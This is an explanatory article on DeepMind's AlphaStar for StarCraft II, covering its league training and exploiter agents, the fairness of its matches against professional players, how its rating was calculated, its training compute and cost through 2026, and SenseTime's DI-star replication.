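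That even mixture is the game's Nash equilibrium, a way of playing that no opponent can exploit. Fictitious play provably approaches such an equilibrium in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. The proof assumes that each new version is a best response to the mixture, which neural-network training only approximates. It also applies to the whole mixture of versions, whereas DeepMind wanted one agent per race that played well by itself. DeepMind found that fictitious self-play didn't produce strong StarCraft II agents.

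### How AlphaStar picks an opponent

Fictitious self-play wastes many games. After weeks of training, the agent beats most old versions nearly every time and learns little from doing so again. AlphaStar instead uses prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP), which chooses opponents according to the agent's record against them. If A is the agent in training, the chance of drawing a saved opponent B is

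P(B) = f(P[A beats B]) / Σ f(P[A beats C])

where the sum runs over all the saved opponents C, and f converts a win rate x into a weight. The usual choice is f(x) = (1 − x)ᵖ, which gives no games to an opponent that the agent always beats. A larger exponent p concentrates more of the games on the hardest opponents. The alternative f(x) = x(1 − x) is largest at a win rate of 50%, so it favours opponents of about the agent's own strength.

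For an agent that wins 90%, 50% and 20% of its games against three opponents, the rules divide its games as follows, with p = 2:

| Agent's win rate | Uniform | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 50% | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 20% | 33% | 71% | 32% |

The difference between uniform and weighted sampling grows with the number of opponents. Suppose the agent beats 99 saved players 90% of the time but wins only 10% of its games against one player that has found an effective trick. Under uniform sampling, the agent faces that player in 1% of its games, and learning to beat the trick would raise its average win rate by less than one percentage point. Weighting each opponent by (1 − x)², where x is the agent's win rate against that opponent, gives the same player 45% of the games. Vinyals and colleagues describe this as a shift from maximizing the average result toward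 maximizing the worst one. They argue that the shift matters more in a game with many cycles, where a high average can hide an easily exploited weakness.

An agent that concentrates on hard opponents could forget how to beat the ones it has stopped playing. To prevent this, separate programs keep testing the agents in training against the saved players and updating the win rates. If an agent starts losing to an old opponent, that opponent's weight rises and the agent plays it again.

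The weight (1 − x)ᵖ is highest for an opponent that wins every game, although the agent may learn almost nothing from repeated defeats. AlphaStar therefore uses x(1 − x) for agents that are struggling.

### The three kinds of agent in the league

PFSP can only choose among strategies that a player has already used. If every saved player is a former version of the same agent, they may all share a weakness that none will exploit. League training adds agents to find such weaknesses. DeepMind compares them to a practice partner who helps a friend improve by exposing the friend's flaws instead of trying to beat everyone.

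The league trained twelve agents at once. For each race there was one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. All began from the imitation policy and periodically added frozen copies of themselves, called players, to a shared pool. The rules differed by role:

| | Main agent | Main exploiter | League exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 35% self-play, 50% PFSP against all saved players, 15% forgotten opponents and past main exploiters | Current main agents, or their saved versions when these are too strong | PFSP against all saved players |
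| Saves a copy | Every 2 billion steps | On beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | On beating every saved player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
| Returns to the imitation policy | Never | After every save | With 25% probability after a save |

**Main agents** have to beat all opponents, and they are the ones DeepMind later entered in matches against people. Their self-play games are against the current main agents of all three races, so the Protoss agent also practises against the latest Terran and Zerg agents. To guard against forgetting, they play the 15% share against past main exploiters and earlier main agents that they can no longer beat. DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, part of an open-source reinforcement-learning toolkit, reproduces this scheme. It first checks for a past main exploiter that still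 beats the agent too often, then for an earlier main agent that the agent has forgotten how to beat. If it finds neither, it uses the game for self-play, which can raise the share of self-play to 50%.

**Main exploiters** are trained only to find weaknesses in the current main agents. Suppose one learns an early cannon rush that beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games. The training program saves a copy of the exploiter, and because the main agents lose to this copy, PFSP matches them against it often until they learn a defence. Meanwhile, the exploiter restarts from the imitation policy, whose varied human play gives it a chance of finding a different strategy. Without that reset, it would probably keep refining the cannon rush or gradually become another all-round player.

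An exploiter that has just restarted may lose every game to a main agent that has trained for weeks. When its chance of winning is below 20%, it spends half its games on saved versions of the main agents, chosen with the weight x(1 − x), where x is its chance of beating that version. This lets it train against weaker versions first. DI-engine simplifies the rule by switching to saved versions every time the current main agent is too strong.

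**League exploiters** look for strategies that no saved player can handle. They have to beat the old players and the other exploiters as well as the latest main agent, whereas a main exploiter might find a flaw that only the latest main agent has. Main exploiters never train against league exploiters, so a league exploiter's attack can succeed even if a prepared opponent would easily stop it.

At the full run's training speed, two billion steps take roughly eleven hours. Han and colleagues calculate that a main exploiter returned to the imitation policy about once a day and a league exploiter about every two days. AlphaStar's exploiters could become competitive in that time with the main agents, which never restarted. Catching up that quickly requires a great deal of play in a single day, and Han and colleagues found that exploiters trained on a smaller scale couldn't do it.

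Only the main agents receive z, a summary of a human strategy, which keeps their play varied. The exploiters depend on frequent restarts for variety. Vinyals and colleagues observed that the exploiters tried different combinations of units much faster than the main agents did.

### How much the league adds

The experiments on the league used the reduced setting described earlier. The version with a score of 1,540 is the same one that came top in the comparison of human data. It has only main agents, which split their games equally between self-play and PFSP. When DeepMind changed how these agents chose opponents, the results were:

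| Choice of opponents | Elo rating | Worst win rate against own past |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious self-play | 1,143 | 69% |
| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Plain self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| PFSP and self-play | 1,540 | 71% |

The last column measures forgetting. It gives the agent's win rate against the past version it did worst against, averaged over training. The 46% for plain self-play means that the agent typically had an earlier version that beat it more often than not. So the agent cycled through strategies to some extent, even though the KL penalty and z kept it close to human ones.

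Yet plain self-play was only 21 Elo points behind the best method, a much smaller gap than rock-paper-scissors would suggest. A game between the two would be almost even. Self-play always supplies an opponent of equal strength, so the agent quickly improves at everything that helps against all opponents. In this test, that nearly made up for its forgetting. Fictitious self-play forgot little but learned slowly, which fits the concern about games against weak old versions. PFSP was 130 points better than fictitious self-play but still far behind plain self-play. The best method mixed PFSP with self-play, which let the agent learn quickly and forget little. The choice between this mixture and plain self-play would hardly matter against an opponent who plays a single game without preparation, but it would matter more against someone who could play repeatedly and look for a strategy that the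 agent had forgotten.

Adding exploiters improved the main agents further:

| League | Main agent's Elo rating | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

The total gain of 284 points is enough to win roughly seven games in ten against a main agent trained without exploiters. Relative population performance compares whole leagues by the expected result when each uses the mixture of its players that is hardest to exploit. This score rose much more steeply than the rating, but exploiters contribute to it directly as members of the league. The Elo column is therefore a better measure of how much exploiters help the one agent that plays against humans.

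The size of that gain is uncertain. The agents used to set the ratings included 20 early league exploiters from the full training run, so a main agent that had practised against league exploiters was better prepared for the test. Adding exploiters also increases the total amount of play, because each one trains on its own games, and the comparison doesn't show whether a second main agent would have helped as much. On the other hand, exploiters may have contributed more in the full 44-day run, because the experiment lasted only ten billion steps. In that time, a main exploiter that never reached its 70% target would restart only twice, compared with more than 40 times in the full run.

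### Circles among the saved players

DeepMind estimated the win rate of every saved player from the full run against every other. The resulting table, called a payoff matrix, shows whether the league escaped its circles. Nearly all of the roughly 3,000,000 circles mentioned earlier include at least one exploiter, and only about 200 consist entirely of main agents.

Those raw counts overstate the contrast because exploiters made up most of the league. Almost 900 players can form about 121 million groups of three, so around one group in 40 was a circle. Saving a main agent about every eleven hours would give roughly 250 to 300 main players, which can form at least 2.5 million groups, and at most about one in 12,000 of these was a circle. Circles were still about 300 times rarer among the main agents. According to Vinyals and colleagues, recent main agents consistently beat both older main agents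 and exploiters.

The team also calculated the league's Nash equilibrium, the mixture of saved players that is hardest to exploit, at each point in training. Most of the weight fell on recent players. For example, one main player entered the mixture when it was saved on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer agents had completely surpassed it. If training had been cycling through the same strategies, old players should have kept returning to the mixture.

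These results cover only strategies that the league discovered, so DeepMind also tested the main agents against the 17 test opponents, which used hand-picked human strategies and which the main agents never met in training. The main agents beat a growing share of them as training went on. The main exploiters became less successful, which Vinyals and colleagues interpreted as another sign that the main agents were growing robust. It could also mean that a day's training from the imitation policy was no longer enough to find the remaining weaknesses, a problem that later work on ROA-Star tried to solve.

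## Did AlphaStar beat professional players on fair terms?

In December 2018 AlphaStar won all ten of its games against two professionals, but it could see more of the map at once than they could, and it gave precise orders in battle faster than people do. The version that reached Grandmaster in 2019 played under much stricter limits. Its best rating was slightly below that of one of the professionals the earlier version had beaten.

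### The December 2018 matches

AlphaStar first played Dario "TLO" Wünsch, who usually plays Zerg, on 12 December. DeepMind had trained its agents only for Protoss against Protoss, so Wünsch had to play Protoss too. Synced (2019) reports that he prepared with about a hundred games and rated his Protoss play "not pro level", though still in the top percentile of players. AlphaStar won 5–0. A week later, after further training, it beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz by the same score. This result was more meaningful because Komincz specializes in Protoss and DeepMind described him as one of the ten strongest Protoss players.

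All ten games took place on the one map the agents had trained for. Each professional also faced a different agent in every game, because DeepMind drew the agents, without repeats, from the league's Nash equilibrium mixture. In an ordinary five-game match, a player can use what they learn about an opponent in one game to prepare for the next. Wünsch and Komincz had less opportunity to do this, since the next agent might not share the last one's weaknesses.

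AlphaStar also saw more of the map at once than a human, who sees one screenful in detail and has to move the camera to see the rest. It received the attributes of every unit on the whole map, except those hidden by the fog of war. It gave orders by specifying units and coordinates directly, so it could not misclick.

### Speed and precision

DeepMind argued that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. AlphaStar averaged 277 actions per minute, compared with 390 for Komincz and 678 for Wünsch, and took 350 milliseconds on average to react.

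The average action rates are misleading because players issue many commands that have no effect on the game. Five days after publishing the figures, DeepMind added that Wünsch's average came partly from rapid-fire hotkeys, and that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. An average also hides changes in speed, since an agent can act slowly while it builds its base and very quickly during the few seconds that decide a battle.

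Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined this timing for the research group AI Impacts. In the second game against Komincz, AlphaStar had a lower average than Komincz (180 actions per minute against 270) and a lower five-second peak (495 against 615). But Komincz reached his peak early in the game, by switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving either new orders. AlphaStar reached its peak in the battle that probably won the game, while it was concentrating fire on the most vulnerable enemy units, lifting others off the ground with a special ability and steering its own units out of danger.

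For comparison, Korzekwa measured five-second peaks in 15 games between professionals. Outside combat, the players often reached 550 to 600 APM, partly by holding down a key to repeat a command. In combat, they usually peaked between 200 and 350. Korzekwa found no clear case above 400 to 450 after discounting redundant clicks and economic commands, and one player won with a combat peak of 215. Against Komincz, AlphaStar exceeded 400 APM for five seconds of combat on 14 occasions, and the lowest peak among its five wins was just under 500. These peaks included no redundant or misplaced clicks.

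Korzekwa concludes that AlphaStar probably won through speed, but considers the question harder to settle than many of DeepMind's critics believed. The measurements depend on judging by eye which actions belong to a battle, and the replay software could misplace events by a few seconds, which matters when each measurement covers only five. The measurements are still good enough to establish that AlphaStar had a large advantage in combat, but not to determine whether it would have won without it, because better strategy can partly make up for slower control.

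### The live game with a camera

After the December matches, DeepMind trained a version of AlphaStar that had to move a camera and could see details only on its current screen. In games against other agents, this version reached an estimated rating above 7,000, almost as high as a version without the camera. DeepMind took this as further evidence that the wider view hadn't determined the outcome of the matches.

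On 24 January 2019, during the broadcast announcing the December results, Komincz played the camera version of AlphaStar live and won. He found a form of harassment that it couldn't respond to sensibly. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* stressed that AlphaStar had lost as soon as one of its superhuman advantages was removed.

The camera was one of several differences. This agent had trained for seven days, about half as long as the agents that beat Komincz in December. Agents with that little training had lost 94% of their games against the longer-trained ones. Komincz had also already played AlphaStar five times. Korzekwa suspects that the camera and the short training mattered most, since the agent seemed less able to deal with events on opposite sides of the map. But all the agents may have had this weakness, and Komincz may have needed six games to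 find it. The agent's rating above 7,000 doesn't rule this out, because the agents it played may never have tried that kind of harassment.

### What DeepMind changed in 2019

For the 2019 version, DeepMind trained new agents for all three races, with a camera from the start. The agents received only the owner, type and position of visible enemy units outside the camera view. The camera made the game harder. In tests by Vinyals and colleagues, agents trained only by imitation won 87% of games against the Elite bot with the camera and 96% without it.

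DeepMind also tightened the limit on actions, from 50 in five seconds for the December agents to 22, including camera movements, for the new ones. The new limit works out to 264 agent actions per minute. DeepMind explains that the game counts one agent action as up to three, because it can select units, give them an order and choose a target. A five-second burst could therefore register as 792 APM.

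Vinyals and colleagues published the speeds from the games on Battle.net. The 99.9th percentile measures peak speed, leaving out the most extreme moments.

| Race | AlphaStar's average APM | Humans' average APM | AlphaStar's 99.9th percentile | Humans' 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terran | 200 | 260 | 554 | 789 |
| Protoss | 205 | 234 | 537 | 907 |
| Zerg | 259 | 317 | 823 | 1,663 |

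The Zerg agent's peak is above 792, presumably because these figures cover intervals shorter than five seconds. AlphaStar was slower than the humans on every measure, but the human figures again include redundant clicks and held-down keys. Replays that players posted after recognizing AlphaStar online are stronger evidence of a real change. In the ones Korzekwa looked at, AlphaStar peaked at 380 APM, outside combat.

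Higher speed might not have made the 2019 agents stronger. In the reduced experiment described earlier, looser speed limits weakened the agent significantly, as did stricter ones. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that a faster agent may spend its training refining its control of units instead of learning varied strategies. A longer training run might have given it time for both.

The new agents reacted late to surprises. They chose how long to wait between observations, and this wait averaged 370 milliseconds but could last several seconds. Processing and network delays added about 110 milliseconds. If an attack began just after an observation, AlphaStar typically took almost half a second to respond.

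Some differences from human play remained. AlphaStar still didn't use a mouse or read an image of the screen. Its list of units included facts that a human has to remember or infer, such as an enemy's armour upgrades and the time until its weapon can fire again. It could place orders outside the camera view more accurately than a person can, though it was less accurate within the view.

Wünsch, who advised DeepMind on the limits, wrote that the agent's control was excellent but "doesn't feel superhuman", and not beyond what a human could theoretically achieve. He noticed that it didn't always catch everything when he did several things at once. He had lost to the December version, so he was well placed to compare the two, but by then he was on the AlphaStar team and an author of its paper. Some outside players were less convinced. According to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players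 at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, people who studied the replays saw actions that would be extremely difficult, if not impossible, for a human. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that such matches have no generally accepted definition of fairness. The 2019 conditions were much fairer than the earlier ones but still differed between the two sides.

### How DeepMind calculated the rating

The 2019 agents played on Blizzard's European server against people who had agreed to possible matches against AlphaStar. Most players on the server had agreed, but they didn't know which opponent was AlphaStar, and AlphaStar wasn't given its opponents' identities. Blizzard's matchmaking system chose the opponents and picked the map from a set of four.

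DeepMind first tested agents from the middle of training, after 27 days of training. It stopped this test when players noticed that three accounts had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period. When it tested the final agents, it spread the games over several accounts, and each agent played 30 games.

With the games divided in this way, no single account had a meaningful rating. The team instead used Blizzard's model of how ratings predict results:

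P(AlphaStar wins) = Φ((r − rᵢ)/568)

Here r is AlphaStar's rating, rᵢ is the opponent's, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between the ratings into AlphaStar's probability of winning. Equal ratings give 50%, and a lead of 275 points gives 69%. The team chose the r that made the agent's actual wins and losses most probable. An agent that won 20 of 30 games against opponents all rated 6,000 would get a rating of about 6,245. To check the method, the team applied it to Wünsch's latest 200 games and got 6,334, almost the same as the average of 6,336 that Battle.net reported.

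AlphaStar's final ratings were 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg. All three were in the Grandmaster range, a league Blizzard reserves for the top 200 players in each region, and above 99.8% of the server's roughly 90,000 ranked players. The three agents together won 61 of their 90 games.

With only thirty games, the formula implies a standard error of about 130 points even against evenly matched opponents, so the true rating could easily be 250 points higher or lower. The Protoss agent's lead over the Terran agent could be due to chance, but its 440-point lead over the Zerg agent probably isn't. Wünsch's rating is only 61 points above the Protoss agent's, so under the model he would be a very slight favourite against it if he played his usual race.

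AlphaStar's results at different rating gaps followed Blizzard's model closely, as those of top human players do, so its rating describes its chances in a single game reasonably well. A series against the same person is a different test, because professionals study one another's replays and prepare for particular opponents. AlphaStar's opponents met an unknown account, and DeepMind kept changing the accounts. Vinyals and colleagues say they chose these conditions to measure strength against a stable pool of players, and that the test doesn't directly measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

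### Weaknesses that players found

Players found several weaknesses once DeepMind had released the replays. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, the paper on Tencent's ROA-Star, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023) report that Grandmaster players easily beat AlphaStar with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush. By their count, AlphaStar won 11 and lost 3 of its Protoss-against-Protoss games against non-professionals, so the evidence from that match-up is only three losses. Tencent also had an interest in showing that its own agent was better.

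Still, the cannon rush should have been familiar. DeepMind reported that cannon rushes were common early in the training of the December version, before other strategies displaced them. The 2019 team also included one among its 17 test opponents. The main agents improved against those opponents, but that didn't guarantee they could defend against every human version of the rush. Huang and colleagues blamed poor scouting. AlphaStar rarely sent units to see what its opponent was building, so it could discover the gun towers too late.

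The LessWrong essay *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* (2019) argues more broadly that AlphaStar carried out a few openings very well but hardly adapted them to what the opponent did. Its author, a long-time viewer of StarCraft II, writes that the Zerg agents relied on early attacks that were easy to defend against for an opponent who expected them. This also affected the Terran and Protoss agents, because they had never practised against a Zerg player who holds back and builds a powerful late-game army. Liu's finding that the Zerg agent nearly always used the same Ravager attack online supports this explanation.

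In a comment on the essay, one viewer first wrote that AlphaStar never scouted buildings, then withdrew the claim after watching Vinyals and Wünsch discuss the games on a talk show. They showed AlphaStar checking for a particular Zerg building, but conceded that it was worse at scouting than at other things and that this hurt its play.

AlphaStar also placed buildings badly. In one game, the Terran agent trapped its new units behind its own factories. It could have flown a factory out of the way, but it destroyed one and began rebuilding it before the units could leave. A commenter traced this game to the agent from the middle of training, so the final agent may have been better. Korzekwa describes similar mistakes in other online games, such as crowding units into a dangerous bottleneck to reach a single enemy and sticking with tactics that were clearly failing.

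The essay attributes all this to AlphaStar's lack of causal reasoning. A human can think, "If I build here, the opponent could attack there." AlphaStar had to learn the right response from games in which some agent in the league had made that attack. Other readers doubted that this is a difference in principle, since AlphaGo Zero's network can play Go at a professional level without searching ahead, even in positions it never saw in training. One reply was that AlphaGo Zero's network was trained with the help of search, while AlphaStar's was not. Whichever view is right, the strategies missing from the league largely explain the losses.

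### The BlizzCon games

Shortly after the paper appeared, DeepMind took AlphaStar to BlizzCon, Blizzard's annual convention, where visitors lined up to play it, according to *Take That, Humans!*, a DeepLearning.AI news item. Its most prominent opponent was the Zerg player Serral, the 2018 world champion. AlphaStar won four of their five games, according to a later comment by the LessWrong essay's author, who had earlier written that AlphaStar almost never won a game against the top few players.

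AlphaStar played three of the five games as Protoss, the race with its highest rating, and won them all. Its economy was excellent, and it controlled several Disruptors at once, units whose attacks are very hard for a human to coordinate during a battle. But it left gaps between its buildings that let Zerg units reach its workers, and it lost a whole army after building the wrong units. It won its one game as Zerg with an early attack that barely succeeded. It lost its one game as Terran because it prepared for an early Zerg attack and kept building the same units after Serral's late-game army had begun to destroy them.

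Serral played without a warm-up and without his own equipment. Another commenter points to a streamer who played AlphaStar at the same event under the same handicaps and won seven of ten games. The commenter thinks the streamer had largely worked out how to beat it by the end.

Both samples are too small to show much about who was stronger. If two players were equal, a given one would win at least four games out of five about 19% of the time, and at least seven out of ten about 17% of the time. The ten-game series is still informative because it comes closer than the Battle.net test to the repeated play that Vinyals and colleagues did not measure. Tencent later tested repeated play more thoroughly by having ROA-Star play 20-game series against individual professionals.

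### What "superhuman" means here

Experts disagreed about the 2019 result partly because they applied different standards. Jon Dodge, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, told Scientific American that he hadn't expected AI to "essentially be superhuman" at StarCraft II so soon. David Churchill considered AlphaStar the strongest program for any StarCraft game, but said it was still vulnerable to strategies it hadn't seen and was not close to world-champion level.

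The December 2018 agents were superhuman during battles, if "superhuman" means faster and more precise than any person. In chess and Go, the word usually means that a program reliably beats the best human players, and AlphaStar didn't meet that standard. Its three final agents were on average in the top 0.15% of players on the European server, which leaves roughly 135 people above them in that region alone. The games against Serral suggest that AlphaStar could beat a champion on a given day, but five games are too few to show that it would do so reliably. An even stricter standard is that no human could learn to beat the agent, however often they played it. The cannon-rush losses conflict with that, and the streamer's results probably do too.

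AlphaStar's strategies are harder to judge. Wünsch said after the December games that it had shown him ideas he hadn't thought of. DeepMind's example of a discovery was training more workers than a base needs, which makes it easier to recover from raids. Nearly two years later, a LessWrong commenter looked for this in professional play and knew of no professional who had built extra workers for that reason in 1,003 games of the GSL, a leading Korean tournament. Professionals apparently concluded that the idea was a mistake, though it may have suited AlphaStar's style of play.

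## What did AlphaStar's training consume?

Training AlphaStar's final agents took 384 specialized machine-learning devices and about 50,000 CPU cores over 44 days. Once trained, each agent ran on a single high-end consumer GPU when it played on Battle.net.

### Where the computing went

Training consists mostly of running the game, choosing actions and updating the network. Copies of StarCraft II run on ordinary processors (CPUs) and send each observation to an actor, which returns an action. The learner then updates the network from the resulting trajectories.

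The actors and learners run on tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google designs for the arithmetic of neural networks. DeepMind used the third generation, TPU v3, in devices with eight cores each. The figures that Vinyals and colleagues published give this division of hardware:

| Task | Each agent | League of 12 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Running the game | 4,200 CPU cores | 50,400 CPU cores |
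| Choosing actions | 128 TPU cores | 1,536 TPU cores |
| Updating the network | 128 TPU cores | 1,536 TPU cores |

Each agent played 16,000 matches at a time, or nearly four per CPU core, and the whole league played 192,000. The CPUs were "preemptible", meaning the provider could reclaim them at any moment. Such machines are cheap, and they suit this work because the matches run independently, so losing a machine interrupts only the few games on it.

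Choosing actions took as many TPU cores as learning did. Each actor device served about 1,000 matches, so it could group waiting observations and run the network on all of them together. This required fewer cores than handling one observation at a time, because a TPU is built to do many similar calculations at once. Vinyals and colleagues report that this was much more efficient than earlier systems, including IMPALA.

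For every update, each of the learner's 128 cores processed four sequences, and the learner combined the results into a single change to the weights. It processed about 50,000 agent steps per second.

Each of the twelve agents had the same amount of hardware, so three quarters of it went to the nine exploiters, which DeepMind never entered in the rated games. In the smaller experiment described earlier, adding exploiters raised the main agent's rating by 284 points. They may have had a similar benefit in the full run.

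Tencent's TStarBot1 had used almost as many CPUs as one AlphaStar agent, but only one GPU and a day or two of training. DI-star and Tencent's later agents also trained with much less compute than AlphaStar.

### How long the agents played

Vinyals and colleagues don't report the total amount of play, but it can be estimated from the learner's speed. There are about 3.8 million seconds in 44 days, and the learner used each trajectory twice, so each agent generated

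50,000 × 3,800,000 ÷ 2 ≈ 9.5 × 10¹⁰ new steps.

AlphaStar waited 0.37 seconds on average between observations. At that pace, each agent's steps add up to about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds, or 1,100 years of play at normal speed. The twelve agents together played the equivalent of about 13,000 years.

The weakest part of this estimate is the average wait of 0.37 seconds, which describes the trained agent. Waits may have been longer or shorter earlier in training. An average of 0.2 seconds would give about 600 years per agent, and 0.5 seconds would give about 1,500.

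Running 16,000 matches at normal speed for 44 days would have produced about 1,900 years of play. If the estimate of 1,100 years is right, the games ran at a little over half speed, which is plausible when four of them share a core and each has to wait for the network's decisions.

DeepMind spent 14 days training the version that beat Wünsch and Komincz in December 2018. It used 16 TPU devices per agent, half as many as in 2019, and reported that each agent experienced up to 200 years of play. That is about 0.9 years per device per day, close to the 0.8 estimated for 2019.

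Fortune's *Artificial intelligence can now beat nearly everyone at video game StarCraft 2* (2019) gives a much lower figure, saying the system played the equivalent of 200 human years in the 44-day run. This figure probably comes from the earlier version of AlphaStar. If each agent had played only 200 years in 44 days, the 2019 system would have generated experience at about a third of the earlier system's rate, despite having twice the hardware.

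StarCraft II had been on sale for a little over nine years when DeepMind published the 2019 results, so someone who had played nonstop since its release would have had less than 1% of one agent's 1,100 years of experience. A professional who had practised ten hours a day over that time would have played for just under four years in total, about 1/300 as much as the agent.

The agents' own games also far outnumbered the human ones. If a match lasts ten minutes, each agent played nearly 60 million matches in its 1,100 years of play, compared with 971,000 human replays in the training set, so at least 98% of the games it learned from were its own.

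### How many operations the training took

Researchers often compare training runs by the number of arithmetic operations they performed, since this doesn't depend on prices. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a database of AI models, puts AlphaStar at 1.1 × 10²³ operations. The database includes these other models from the same period:

| Model | Published | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | October 2017 | 6.5 × 10²⁰ |
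| T5-11B (language) | October 2019 | 3.3 × 10²² |
| AlphaStar | October 2019 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| OpenAI Five (the team game Dota 2) | December 2019 | 6.7 × 10²² |
| GPT-3 (language) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ |

AlphaStar used about 170 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero and three times as much as T5-11B, a Google language model that came out a week earlier. GPT-3, which came out seven months after AlphaStar, used more than AlphaStar did.

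The figure for AlphaStar is approximate. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains that when developers don't report the number of operations, the institute can multiply the number of chips by their top speed, the training time and the share of that speed they reached, which is typically 30–50%. A TPU v3 device can perform at most about 420 trillion operations per second, so 384 of them could have performed 6.1 × 10²³ operations in 44 days. The database's figure is only 18% of that maximum, while the typical range would give 1.8 to 3.1 × 10²³. The database's figure may still be closer to the truth, because half of the devices were choosing actions, and chips usually spend more time idle when choosing actions than when training on large batches. The true number could plausibly be up to three times the database's figure.

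### What the run cost in 2019

The Register's *Thought you were good at StarCraft?* (2019) priced the run at Google's public rate of $8 an hour for each TPU v3 device:

384 devices × 1,056 hours × $8 = $3,244,032

Each device has eight cores, so this equals one dollar for each of the run's 3.2 million TPU-core-hours. It comes to about $270,000 per agent. At the estimated amount of play, an hour of experience cost less than three cents, so the bill was large because the method needed so much experience.

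DeepMind probably paid less than the cloud price, as The Register points out, because Google's parent company owns both DeepMind and the cloud service. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) compares cloud prices with the cost of owning the hardware, which includes electricity and the value that the chips, servers and network equipment lose during the run. For the large models in the study, cloud prices were about twice the owner's cost on average. If AlphaStar was typical, its final run cost Google about $1.6 million, so a reasonable range is $1.6 million to $3.2 million.

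A team that had to buy the hardware would need much more money upfront. Cottier and colleagues assume that hardware loses value as newer chips offer more computation per dollar. At their rate, it loses only about 4% of its value in 44 days, so buying it would cost about 25 times as much as the run. Renting avoids this expense if a cloud company has several hundred devices available at once.

The range covers only the TPUs in the final league run. It leaves out several other costs, some of which can be estimated roughly:

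- **CPUs.** The game used about 53 million core-hours. Each cent per core-hour would add about $530,000, so even at the discounted price of preemptible machines this was a substantial cost.
- **Published ablations.** DeepMind trained roughly twenty agents for its experiments on exploration, opponents, speed limits and update rules. If each used the same hardware as a league agent for ten billion steps, it would have cost about $14,000 at the public rate, or about $300,000 for all of them.
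- **Other experiments.** The range also excludes the imitation phase, the December 2018 version and any failed runs. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a large model takes between 1.2 and 4 times the computation of its final run. Applied to AlphaStar, this gives a total of $2 million to $13 million for the TPUs, including the ablations. The multiplier comes mainly from language models, so it may not fit a project that had to develop a new training method.
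- **Staff.** The AlphaStar paper has 42 authors. Cottier and colleagues' middle assumptions are that a contributor spends a fifth of their time on a project and costs $330,000 a year, including shares. On those assumptions, the authors' work cost about $2.8 million a year. The pay data are more recent than AlphaStar, but many of the authors probably spent much more than a fifth of their time on it.

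Staff may therefore have cost as much as the final run. For the four language models that Cottier and colleagues examined in detail, research staff accounted for 29–49% of development costs and electricity for 2–6%. A group repeating the work needs experienced engineers as well as the $3.2 million, although it can skip some of the original experimentation by following the published method.

### What the same run would cost in 2026

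The price of computation has fallen considerably since 2019. Cottier and colleagues use an improvement in chips' performance per dollar of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 38%. Over the seven years to December 2026, this compounds to a factor of about ten:

10^(0.14 × 7.1) ≈ 10

On this trend, the TPU part of AlphaStar's final run would cost about $330,000 to rent, or $160,000 for a company that owned the chips. Both figures extrapolate from past data, and actual rental prices also depend on demand. The trend is for 32-bit arithmetic, and chips have improved faster in less precise formats, so a run that could tolerate lower precision might be cheaper.

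Other features of AlphaStar could raise the cost. Its network has only 139 million weights, and it is hard to use a modern chip fully with such a small network. The game also has to run on CPUs, whose prices may not have fallen in step with those of the chips that run the network. If CPU time had become no cheaper, it could now cost more than those chips. Several hundred thousand dollars is therefore a better guess for the total than $160,000. Many companies and some well-funded university groups could afford that, but only if the run worked the first time.

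AlphaStar's training used a tiny fraction of the computation used in the largest current runs. Epoch AI's database lists 5 × 10²⁶ operations on 200,000 chips for Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025. This is about 4,500 times AlphaStar's total. Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in July 2026, but estimated that computation at the frontier grows about fivefold each year. If that growth has continued, the largest run in December 2026 is about ten times the size of Grok 4's. From their cost trend, Cottier and colleagues projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion to train by the start of 2027, several thousand times the estimated price of repeating AlphaStar's run.

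Computing capacity has grown just as much. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated how many runs were possible in a month. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, so twenty such runs would take as many operations as training AlphaStar about 3,800 times. The data center could perform the same number of operations as AlphaStar's 44 days of training in about eleven minutes.

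In practice, it couldn't train AlphaStar nearly that fast. Fitting 13,000 years of play into eleven minutes would require more than 600 million simultaneous matches at normal speed. Even with enough CPUs to run them, the agents would learn little, because they improve by playing with updated weights against opponents that have also improved. Extra hardware can speed up each round of play and learning, but the rounds still have to happen one after another.

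## How was DI-star built, and how strong is it?

The Chinese company SenseTime repeated AlphaStar's method on a smaller scale and released the result as DI-star. DI-star is part of OpenDILab, SenseTime's open-source project for decision-making AI. OpenDILab also produced the DI-engine toolkit, and PyPI's *DI-engine* page lists DI-star among the toolkit's applications.

The project's code repository dates from July 2021. The developers added the training code in January 2022 and a training guide that April, according to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. Anyone can download one agent trained only on human games and several trained further by self-play. Four of the self-play agents tend to use a particular style, such as an early rush with Roaches or an army of flying Mutalisks. All the agents play only Zerg against Zerg. The developers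 planned to release stronger agents but still listed them as work in progress in late 2024. The code was last changed in March 2025, according to Good First Issue's *opendilab repositories*.

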